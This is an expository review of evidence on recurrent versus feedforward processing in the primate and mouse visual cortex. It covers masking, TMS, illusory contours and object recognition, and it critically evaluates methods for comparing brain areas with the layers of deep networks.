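In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000), Victor Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema compared how soon different visual areas respond to a picture. Signals reach many areas very quickly, in a first pass called the *feedforward sweep*. Neurons then keep firing, and what they respond to changes as signals arrive from neighbours in the same area and from higher areas. This later activity is called *recurrent processing*. Lamme and Roelfsema think the sweep quickly groups combinations of features that the visual system is wired to detect, but probably can't produce awareness. In many cases, they say, a person becomes aware of an object only after recurrent processing.

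Feedforward and feedback activity overlap in time but arrive in different layers of V1. The cortex has several layers of cells, which are unrelated to the layers of a deep network. *Beyond the feedforward model* describes recordings from macaque V1 in which early activity mostly reflected input to the middle layers, while later activity reflected feedback to the layers above and below.

Disrupting V1 at different moments also suggests that its later activity matters for awareness. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the scalp to induce a brief current in the cortex underneath. The first signals from a picture can reach V1 in about 35 milliseconds, but a pulse over V1 and V2 suppresses awareness most when it comes about 100 milliseconds after the picture. Feedback has had time to arrive by then, but V1 is also still receiving signals from the eye, so the timing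 doesn't prove that the pulse disrupts feedback.

*Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), a reply to Lamme, gives reasons to doubt that it is either. People may consciously perceive the gist of a scene from the feedforward sweep alone, so recurrent processing may not be necessary. Studies of perceptual suppression have also found recurrent processing of objects that people don't see, which suggests that it isn't sufficient. The second objection is less damaging to Lamme and Roelfsema's 2000 claim, which was only that awareness requires recurrent processing.

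### Two explanations of masking

Backward masking looks like good evidence that seeing a target depends on feedback. On Lamme's account, the first feedforward sweep from the target passes through V1 normally, but the mask reduces the feedback from higher areas, so the target stays invisible even though V1 responded to it.

In *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*, Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2008) explain the same illusion without feedback. Many visual neurons fire a burst when a stimulus appears and another, the after-discharge, when it disappears. Active neurons also inhibit their neighbours (lateral inhibition), so the mask's burst can suppress the target's after-discharge if the two coincide. In monkey V1, backward masking suppressed the target's after-discharge but spared the first response. Both theories predict that this early response survives, so its survival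 alone can't distinguish between them.

In Macknik's experiments with Margaret Livingstone, people judged which of two masked targets was longer. Masking was strongest when the mask ended about 100 milliseconds after the target ended. A 100-millisecond mask therefore worked best when it started about 100 milliseconds after the onset of a 100-millisecond target, but about 500 milliseconds after the onset of a 500-millisecond one. Feedback set off by the target's onset would have returned long before the later mask appeared. Macknik and Martinez-Conde conclude that the late activity can't be feedback.

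This argument counts against feedback triggered only by a target's onset. But higher areas may also respond when the target disappears, and feedback from that response would be timed to the target's disappearance, as the after-discharge is. Lamme's group reported that removing the visual areas beyond V1 in a monkey reduced late activity in V1. Macknik and Martinez-Conde reasonably reply that such a large operation damages too much of the brain to isolate one cause.

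Macknik and Martinez-Conde's other argument uses a target shown to one eye and a mask shown to the other. People find this kind of masking as strong as the ordinary kind. They reason that if early neurons showed masking only because later neurons fed it back, a mask in one eye should suppress neurons driven by the other. In monkeys, they found no such suppression in the LGN or in V1 neurons driven by one eye, and only weak suppression in some V1 neurons driven by both. In people, fMRI first showed the suppression beyond V2. They infer that the areas that maintain awareness of simple targets start at V3.

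The monkey recordings are evidence against feedback as the general cause of masking in early areas. The inference about awareness is weaker because an fMRI signal adds up activity over seconds. The small late component in V1 that Lamme's theory is about could disappear without changing the total much.

### Disrupting V1 after the motion area

A TMS pulse over visual cortex can make people see a *phosphene*, a brief flash or patch of light. If the pulse is over the human counterpart of MT, often called V5, the phosphene may move. In 2001 Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh evoked moving phosphenes this way and disrupted V1 with a second pulse. The phosphenes vanished when the V1 pulse came slightly after the V5 pulse. Pascual-Leone and Walsh concluded in *Fast backprojections from the motion to the primary visual area* that feedback from V5 to V1 acts early and is critical for awareness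 of motion. Estimates of how long this feedback takes range from 5 to 45 milliseconds.

Evoking a phosphene by stimulating V5 and then disrupting V1 avoids the main difficulty in interpreting damage to V1, which cuts off both input to later areas and feedback from them. The phosphene doesn't start in the eye, so V5 doesn't depend on V1 for its input. If disrupting V1 afterwards abolishes the phosphene, V1 must normally contribute something after V5 has become active. V1 might still only pass the signal on to a third area, so its later contribution could be necessary without being the last step.

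*Awareness in primary visual cortex* describes a related test of G.Y., the patient who had lost most of V1 on one side. He saw phosphenes when Cowey and Walsh stimulated his intact hemisphere, but not when they stimulated the surviving visual areas on the damaged side. Yet he had reported some awareness of fast movement in his blind field. V1 may therefore be necessary for a phosphene but not for every experience of real motion, perhaps because a magnetic pulse produces cruder activity than a moving object does.

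Signals about real motion can reach V5 by two routes, an early one that bypasses V1 and a later one that passes through it. *Decoupling of early V5 motion processing from visual awareness* (2018) tested whether input by the early route depends on the motion's speed. Volunteers judged stimuli moving at 4.4 or 23 degrees per second while receiving TMS pulses at one of six delays. Pulses over V5 began to impair judgements of the fast motion earlier, at about 53 milliseconds. V5's role in vision may therefore depend on the speed of the stimulus as well as timing. Its earliest activity can help people judge motion without being closely tied to what they are aware of.

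### Phosphenes from the parietal cortex

Fried, Elkin-Frankston and colleagues (2011), in *Characterization of Visual Percepts Evoked by Noninvasive Stimulation of the Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, seem at first to report the opposite result. They evoked phosphenes by stimulating over the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, and over the parietal cortex, further up. The parietal phosphenes were about the same size as the occipital ones and moved with the person's gaze in the same way. They should have been larger and less dependent on gaze, because cells in the parietal region have larger receptive fields and some may represent locations in the surroundings instead of positions relative to the eye.

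One explanation is that parietal stimulation evokes phosphenes by activating the occipital site. To test this, the researchers applied one pulse a second to one of the sites for 15 minutes, which temporarily makes the cortex less excitable. They then measured the *phosphene threshold*, the pulse strength needed to evoke a phosphene about half the time. Among 20 people, suppressing either site raised the threshold at that site but left the threshold at the other unchanged.

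Parietal phosphenes don't depend on the occipital site that Fried and colleagues targeted. This would contradict Pascual-Leone and Walsh if the site were V1, but it was probably outside V1. The coil was two centimetres to the side of the midline, and the phosphenes appeared in the lower visual field, which V1 represents in a fold on the inner surface of the brain. A focal magnetic pulse doesn't easily reach that fold. Fried and colleagues think they mostly stimulated V2 and V3.

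They propose that both sites activate V1 and that V1 is where people become aware of the phosphenes. A shared third region would explain why the phosphenes look alike even though their thresholds change independently. But the experiment never suppressed V1, so the case for V1 depends on other studies, including those of blindsight. Their method also lowers excitability for minutes, so it can't test whether V1 is needed at a particular moment.

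Fried and colleagues also cite recordings by Taylor and colleagues, in which brain activity did not differ between seen and unseen phosphenes until 160 to 200 milliseconds after the pulse. If V1 makes its critical contribution within 45 milliseconds, much processing may occur between that contribution and the difference recorded at the scalp. The later activity could be more closely related to the percept, or could reflect noticing the phosphene and preparing to report it.

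### Inferred edges in V1

An *illusory contour* is an edge that people see where the picture has none. In the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs, each missing a wedge, look like discs partly covered by a white triangle, whose sides seem to cross the blank space between the discs. A V1 neuron that responds to one of these sides must be responding to more than the light in its receptive field.

Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, looked for neurons in mice that respond to illusory bars. Their main test used four images built from the same notched discs. Two contained an illusory bar, each at a different angle. The other two combined the top half of one with the bottom half of the other, which kept the discs but removed the bars. A neuron that responded to a single disc would therefore respond to one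 image with a bar and one without. About 4.3% of the neurons in V1's upper layers responded to one of the illusory bars and to neither recombined image. These neurons also preferred real lines at the same angle as their illusory bar.

The researchers then trained a linear decoder to tell the four images apart and tested it on responses to a new image with a real bar. The new image shared as many pixels with one of the recombined images as with the matching illusory one. Using V1 recordings, the decoder classified the new image as the illusory one 51% of the time and as the recombined one 22% of the time, so V1's response to the inferred bar resembled its response to a real one. The effect appeared in V1's upper layers but not in layer 4, which receives most of the input from the thalamus. However, the layer 4 recordings came from only two mice.

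Removing the illusory-bar cells from the decoder's input abolished the effect. This shows that these cells carried the decodable information, but it isn't an ablation, because the cells kept working normally in the mouse.

To test causation, Shin and colleagues used light to activate chosen neurons while the mouse saw no picture. They targeted about 18 illusory-bar cells at a time. A decoder trained on visual responses classified the activity of other neurons, excluding any close enough for the light to activate directly. For comparison, they also stimulated *segment cells*, which respond to the individual notched discs. The table gives the median percentage of trials in which the decoder chose the expected illusory image, where chance is 25%.

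| Cells stimulated in V1 | Decoding from other V1 neurons | Decoding from higher areas |
|---|---|---|
| Illusory-bar cells | 37.2% | 27.5% |
| Segment cells | 22.8% | 27.8% |

Activating the illusory-bar cells recreated part of the pattern in the rest of V1, but activating the segment cells did not. On average, the decoder did nearly as well on this artificial activity (40%) as on new responses to real pictures (48%). Shin and colleagues call this *pattern completion*, in which activating a few members of a group brings back the activity of the others.

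They also conclude that segment cells, not illusory-bar cells, drive the representation in higher areas. The right-hand column gives little support for that contrast. The two medians are almost identical, and the result for segment cells only just reached statistical significance, with twice as many stimulated groups as the result for illusory-bar cells. Both types of cell may have had a similar, weak effect.

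The inference may first arise outside V1. In earlier experiments, silencing LM, a higher visual area in the mouse, reduced V1's responses to illusory contours. *Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex* reports a similar result for illusory moving stripes. V1 responded to them later than to real stripes, and inhibiting higher areas weakened only the response to the illusory stripes. Most likely, V1 sends signals about the parts of a picture to higher areas, feedback returns a signal about the whole, and connections within V1 strengthen it. If so, the inferred edge is distributed across stages, even though a decoder can read it from V1.

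An early area can therefore carry content that depends on later ones. In other studies, mice trained to judge real edges could apply what they learned to illusory ones. But the stimulation experiment included no task in which a mouse could report a percept, so it is unknown whether the stimulated mice saw a bar.

### Pictures that take longer to recognise

Feedback may also help with recognising ordinary objects. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, looked for pictures that primates recognise easily but a feedforward network doesn't. They showed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object to 88 people and two monkeys, and compared their accuracy with AlexNet's. They identified 266 "challenge" images, on which the primates did much better, and 149 "control" images, on which the primates and the network did about equally well.

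They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT and trained a separate linear decoder on each 10 milliseconds of activity. For each image, they found when the decoder first matched the monkeys' accuracy. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

Slow input doesn't explain the 30-millisecond delay. IT's responses to the two kinds of image began less than a millisecond apart, and the researchers found no difference in response times in V4. A delay of about 24 milliseconds remained after they equalised contrast and other simple properties across the images. The delay also appeared when the monkeys only looked at the images, so it didn't depend on performing the task.

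Kar and colleagues attribute the extra time to recurrent processing. They found that AlexNet's activity predicted 44% of the explainable variation in IT's early responses but less than 20% of it later. A mask shown straight after the picture also impaired recognition more on challenge images, except when the picture had been visible for 267 milliseconds. The masking result is weaker evidence for recurrence than it seems, because the mask's effect might come from lateral inhibition, as Macknik and Martinez-Conde propose.

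The experiment didn't block any feedback, so it doesn't show where the extra processing happens. Connections within IT could be enough to produce it, or signals could travel to another area and back. *Evidence that recurrent pathways between the prefrontal and inferior temporal cortex* (Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) suggests that the prefrontal cortex is involved.

They also found that decoders trained on IT's activity at around 100 to 130 milliseconds didn't work on its later activity. The same sites carried information about the object in both periods, but in different formats. A claim that IT represents an object in a linearly readable form is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when.

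### Unrolling a recurrent network

Mathematically, a network with loops that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a deeper network without them. Take two areas, A and B, where A receives the image *x* and feedback from B:

*A(t) = f(x, B(t−1))*

*B(t) = g(A(t))*

If B starts at zero, two passes give

*A(1) = f(x, 0), B(1) = g(A(1)), A(2) = f(x, B(1)), B(2) = g(A(2))*

An engineer can build this as a feedforward network, which is called *unrolling*. The network has four layers, *A(1) → B(1) → A(2) → B(2)*, plus a connection from the image straight to the third layer. The first and third layers use the same weights, as do the second and fourth. The third layer is computed after the second, but it represents area A, the earlier of the two areas.

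Unrolling makes it easier to see why lesions and brief disruptions give different evidence. A lesion to A removes the first and third layers together, while a well-timed TMS pulse can disrupt only the third. Pascual-Leone and Walsh used such pulses to test V1's later contribution separately.

If extra layers can substitute for extra processing time, deeper networks should predict late brain activity better. Kar and colleagues found that networks with more than 20 layers predicted IT's late responses about 6 percentage points better than networks with eight layers. They also tested CORnet, a network with four areas that runs in several passes, and found that its early passes were better at predicting early IT activity and its later passes at predicting late activity.

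However, the 30th layer of an ordinary deep network doesn't have to reuse the weights of its tenth, the way an unrolled recurrent network reuses weights across passes. A layer can therefore match late IT activity well without corresponding to a second pass through IT. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) also considers the possibility that recurrence does more than aid feedforward recognition, and that the primate visual cortex uses a recurrent algorithm that solves visual inference in a fundamentally better way.

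In a recurrent network, researchers can intervene on the same part at different moments. Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025) gave a vision transformer a memory that feeds back into its attention step in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*. In each trial of seven time steps, a cue indicated where a striped pattern might later change its angle, and the model had to report any change. Altering attention affected the model's performance when the pattern changed, but had little effect when the cue appeared.

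Morgan and colleagues compare this to stimulation experiments in monkeys. But almost all of the model's attention was already on the cue when it appeared, so raising it further could hardly have helped. Removing attention at that step would be a fairer test of whether the model needs it.

### A site that extends over time

Norcia (2013), in *Linking perception to neural activity as measured by visual evoked potentials*, suggests expanding the bridge locus to include how activity changes over time and across cortical areas. He works with electrical responses recorded from the scalp, which track activity to the millisecond but locate it only roughly. Under his proposal, a linking proposition might have the form "people perceive X whenever neurons Y pass through the states Z in a given order". For a moving phosphene, the sequence could include activity in V5 and then in V1 a few hundredths of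 a second later, so the bridge locus could include both areas.

This answers part of Movshon's anatomical objection, because a sequence can pass through the same area twice. But it is hard to decide where the sequence starts and ends. Norcia describes the bridge locus as the site where activity first determines perception, but if each state fixes the next, the earliest activity in the retina already determines perception. Without a further rule, the sequence could include the whole visual system, from the first flash of light to the report.

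In Teller and Pugh's strict sense, a step is not "necessary" if an experimenter can bypass it. Stimulation over V5 can evoke phosphenes without the retina, the LGN or V1's first response to a picture, so none of these is necessary for that percept. If Pascual-Leone and Walsh are right, V1's later response is necessary, even though it comes from the same neurons only a few hundredths of a second after the first.

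The site is then a set of events rather than a region of the brain, and V1's second response belongs to that set only provisionally. If someone could produce the moving phosphene by stimulating an even later step while V1 was silent, that response would no longer count as part of the site.

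## Evidence from matching brain areas to network layers

Researchers know the order of a network's layers, but they have to partly infer the order of processing in the brain. To compare the two, they show the same pictures to a brain and a network, then look for the layer whose activity best matches each brain area's. If V1 best matches an early layer and IT a late one, the network might help researchers work out how far along each area is in visual processing.

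### Two ways to measure a match

One method uses regression to predict the response of a neuron, or of a single fMRI measurement, from the units of one layer:

*r̂ = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b*

Here *x1* to *xn* are the units' activities. Researchers fit the weights on some pictures and test the predictions on others, as with a linear probe, but the target is a brain response instead of a label. A neuron's response to the same picture varies from trial to trial, so even a perfect model couldn't predict all of it. If 60% of the total variance in a neuron's responses depends on the picture and the layer predicts 30% of the total, the layer explains half of the explainable variance.

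The other method, representational similarity analysis, compares the relations between pictures. According to *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography*, the key idea is that two images that evoke similar responses in the model should also evoke similar responses in the brain. For each pair of pictures *i* and *j*, researchers calculate

*D(i, j) = 1 − correlation(xi, xj)*

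where *xi* is the list of all units' responses to picture *i*. A value of 0 means that the two response patterns rise and fall together across units. These values make up a dissimilarity matrix. The 48 pictures in that experiment gave a 48 × 48 matrix for each layer, with 1,128 different pairs. The match between an area and a layer is the correlation between their two matrices, counting each pair once.

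The table uses an invented example in which two actors are each photographed from the front and from the side. The four photographs form six pairs, and each row represents two of those pairs.

| Pair of photographs | Brain area | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same actor, different views | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Different actors, same view | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Different actors, different views | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

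The brain area's values correlate at −0.40 with the early layer's and at 0.92 with the late layer's. The late layer matches better because, like the brain area, it represents two views of the same actor as the most similar pictures.

Regression and similarity analysis can give different layers as the best match for a brain area. Regression may predict a neuron well from ten useful units in a layer of a thousand. Similarity analysis has no weights to adjust, so the other 990 units can lower the layer's score.

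### Early areas and early layers

For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 pictures of objects from eight categories. The objects appeared in many positions, sizes and poses, against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers also searched for a convolutional network that recognised objects well. They used the neural data only to fit the final regression weights.

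The network had four layers, and each predicted IT better than the one before. The top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT. The third layer predicted V4 best, explaining 51.7% of the explainable variance there. Object categories alone could not account for these results, because a hypothetical model given every picture's category predicted IT much less well than the network did and explained almost none of the variance in V4.

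Güçlü and van Gerven (2015) extended the comparison to people in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*. They used a deep network to map thousands of visual features across the cortex and found that the features became more complex along the ventral stream. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* later reported the same order in macaques, where the layer that best matched V4 came before the layer that best matched IT.

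A network's depth alone doesn't produce this order, although a common interpretation, described by Peters and colleagues, is that later areas differ from earlier ones because their responses take more steps to compute. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on different tasks, and V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1. But both areas matched the same layer in networks trained to find simple edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points, and in an untrained network with the same architecture.

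### Areas without a single best layer

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, made a much broader comparison using similarity analysis. Eight people had looked at thousands of photographs of natural scenes during fMRI. The researchers divided each side of the cortex into 180 regions and compared them with every block of 17 vision transformers. Three groups of regions stood out because their dissimilarity matrices were especially alike from person to person:

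| Group of regions | Where vision transformers matched it |
|---|---|
| Early visual cortex (V1 to V4) | Best in the shallowest layers, then declining |
| Ventral hub, which includes areas selective for scenes | Across a broad range of early and late layers |
| Lateral hub, which includes MT | Best in the deepest layers |

One study proposes that scene information follows two routes from early visual cortex. The first leads to the ventral hub and represents the layout of the scene, while the second leads to the lateral hub and mainly represents people and animals. The arrows between regions point from those whose best-matching layer is shallower to those whose best-matching layer is deeper. The study states that this order is neither anatomical nor evidence of causal direction.

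The ventral hub shows why the depth of the best layer can mislead. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla averaged this depth over the models and coloured each region of a brain map by the result. If half the models matched a region best at 10% of their depth and half at 90%, the map would show 50%, even though no model matched the region best there. The full curve for the ventral hub is more informative, though it is also an average over models. The hub may combine features from several stages, or different models may match it at different depths. Transformers also carry earlier results forward in the residual stream, which could make their layers similar. That can't be the whole explanation, because the match with early visual cortex declined with depth in the same models.

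The researchers also tested language models, giving them written captions instead of the photographs. These models matched the lateral hub even better than the vision models did, and already matched it to some extent at their first layer. Language models don't process pixels, and the people who wrote the captions had already recognised what was in the pictures, so their match must come from similarities between the scenes, such as whether they contain people or animals, and not from shared steps of visual processing. The lateral hub's match with the deep layers of vision models therefore does not by itself show that the hub performs a late step of visual processing.

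How much the lateral hub stands out also depends on the pictures. In another dataset, three participants looked at single objects with little background, and the lateral hub no longer stood out in the comparison with vision models. They also did a different task, so the pictures may not be the only reason. But within the original dataset, the lateral hub's responses became much less alike across participants when the researchers left out scenes with people or animals.

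### Good predictions without a hierarchy

If the order of layers explains why networks predict brain activity well, a network without that order should do worse. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested this with the same fMRI dataset in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*. They trained networks to predict activity in V1, V2, V3 and V4 instead of to recognise objects.

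One network had a single chain of layers that served all four areas. The other had four separate branches, each trained on only one area. Both networks could use every layer to predict the response of each voxel (the small block of brain tissue that one fMRI measurement covers). Either network could therefore have learned to predict V1 from early layers and V4 from late ones.

The bottom half of the layers contributed less to predicting V4 than V1 only in the single-chain network. The researchers measured these layers' unique contribution by how much accuracy the full model lost without them. In the single chain, this contribution fell from roughly 60% of the model's predictive power in V1 to roughly 30% in V4. In the branched network, it was about 75% for V1 to V3 and over 90% for V4.

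The two networks were about equally accurate in V1 to V3, but the branched one was more accurate for 68% of voxels in V4. That network had more adjustable parameters, and neither design had a clear advantage when the researchers equalised capacity.

They also tested whether the features for V4 depended on those for V1. They froze the features a network had learned for one area and trained a new readout to predict the other. If V4 builds on V1, features learned for V4 should also predict V1, but features learned for V1 should predict V4 less well. They measured this dependence on an index where 0 means no dependence and 1 means later areas depend fully on earlier ones. The single-chain network scored 0.9 and the branched network 0.3.

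These results show that accurate predictions of V1 to V4 can't establish whether these areas work in sequence, because a network with a separate branch for each area predicts them just as well as a hierarchical one. They don't show that the brain lacks a hierarchy. Deleting the V1 branch of the network would leave the other three unaffected, while silencing V1 in an animal greatly reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4. St-Yves and colleagues point out this contrast and warn against drawing conclusions about anatomy from the success of either network. Their experiment also left out IT, whose responses may be harder to predict without many successive steps.

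In both networks, the part of the picture that the model used to predict a voxel grew from V1 to V4, as receptive fields do. In a network with a single chain of layers, deeper layers also draw on larger parts of the picture, so such a network may match later areas with deeper layers partly because both have larger receptive fields.

### Feeding brain activity into a network

In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) object that regression and similarity analysis count any shared variation as a match, even if it plays no part in recognising objects. They propose a stricter test that resembles activation patching with brain activity as the source. If V4 corresponds to a certain layer, replacing that layer's activity with V4's should make the network name the object the monkey saw.

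Brain activity and layer activity have different units, so the researchers first fitted a linear map, *W*, from one to the other. For new pictures, they then calculated

*P = g(W·r)*

where *r* is the brain activity, *g* is all the processing after the chosen layer, and *P* is the network's probability for each class. The network was VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. The brain data came from two fMRI datasets and from recordings in V4 and IT of two macaques.

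In all three datasets, every area, even V1, worked best when connected to a late layer. The same researchers found the usual order when they used a standard regression on the macaque data, so the disagreement comes from the methods and not from unusual recordings. They conclude that all the areas contain high-level information about object categories, even if most of their activity reflects simpler properties of the picture.

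Another explanation is that fMRI is too coarse to supply the fine detail that early layers need. A perfect copy of a whole layer would work at any depth, so which layer works best depends partly on where an imperfect copy is good enough.

Sexton and Love reply that anyone who claims a correspondence needs data good enough to support it. They also added random noise to VGG-16's activity and found that later layers tended to remove it instead of amplifying it. When they replaced the brain activity with a compressed version of the picture itself, the earliest layers worked best, so the method isn't inherently biased towards late ones.

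The control with pictures is persuasive about the method in general, but pictures lack the noise and blurring of an fMRI recording. Missing detail is also a different problem from random noise, because later layers can't restore it. If a test can fail because the data were too poor, its failure isn't evidence that V1 differs from an early layer. V1 could also succeed with a late layer without representing categories as such. Photographs of the same kind of object often share colours and textures, which V1 could signal and *W* could convert into activity typical of that category.

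Sexton and Love suggest that V4 receives information about categories from IT through feedback. They tested this on the macaque recordings in steps of 10 milliseconds using *Granger causality*, a measure of whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another beyond what the second signal's own past provides. V4 first predicted IT for overall firing, but IT first predicted V4 for the ability to drive VGG-16 correctly. Feedback would produce this pattern, but so could a third area that sent the information to IT slightly before sending it to V4.

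### Do more accurate networks match the brain better?

Yamins and colleagues also compared thousands of simpler networks and found that those better at recognising objects tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 for networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 for networks optimised for recognition. This suggested that engineers might make networks more like the brain just by improving their performance.

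*Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier comparison of 69 networks, in which networks that classified photographs more accurately generally predicted activity in V4 and IT better. This relationship was absent among networks that classified at least 70% of photographs correctly.

Nonaka and colleagues measured how closely the order of a network's layers follows the order of the brain's visual areas. Using fMRI from three people, they found which of five areas, from V1 to higher visual cortex, best predicted each unit in a network. They then calculated the rank correlation between the units' layers and the areas' positions. They also found which layer best predicted each voxel, calculated the same kind of correlation, and averaged the two. Predicting one person's brain from another's gave a score of 0.59, which they treat as an upper limit.

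| Network | Photographs classified correctly | Hierarchy score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57% | 0.42 |
| Inception-v1 | 70% | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152 | 78% | 0.14 |
| NASNet-Large | 83% | 0.17 |

Across 29 networks, the correlation between accuracy and this score was −0.73. The more accurate networks often had parallel branches or connections that skip layers. Nonaka and colleagues suggest that skip connections disturb the order by carrying features resembling those of early visual areas into late layers. A network with a low score may therefore still have brain-like features, but in a different order or mixed within layers.

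All 29 networks were convolutional, and more accurate vision models have appeared since. These results can't show whether today's best models match the brain better or worse than earlier ones.

### Matched stages and the location of a content

A high score shows that an area and a layer have similarly structured responses to the tested pictures, but not that either one produces that structure. Earlier layers that match less well may do much of the computation that produces it, as with mirror-image tuning in AlexNet.

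The score also does not depend on whether the activity has any effect, because both methods use only the layer's responses to pictures. Sexton and Love's test does require the activity to have an effect, but on VGG-16. It shows that a network can use a translated version of V1's activity to name an object, but not whether the person's own later visual areas use the same information.
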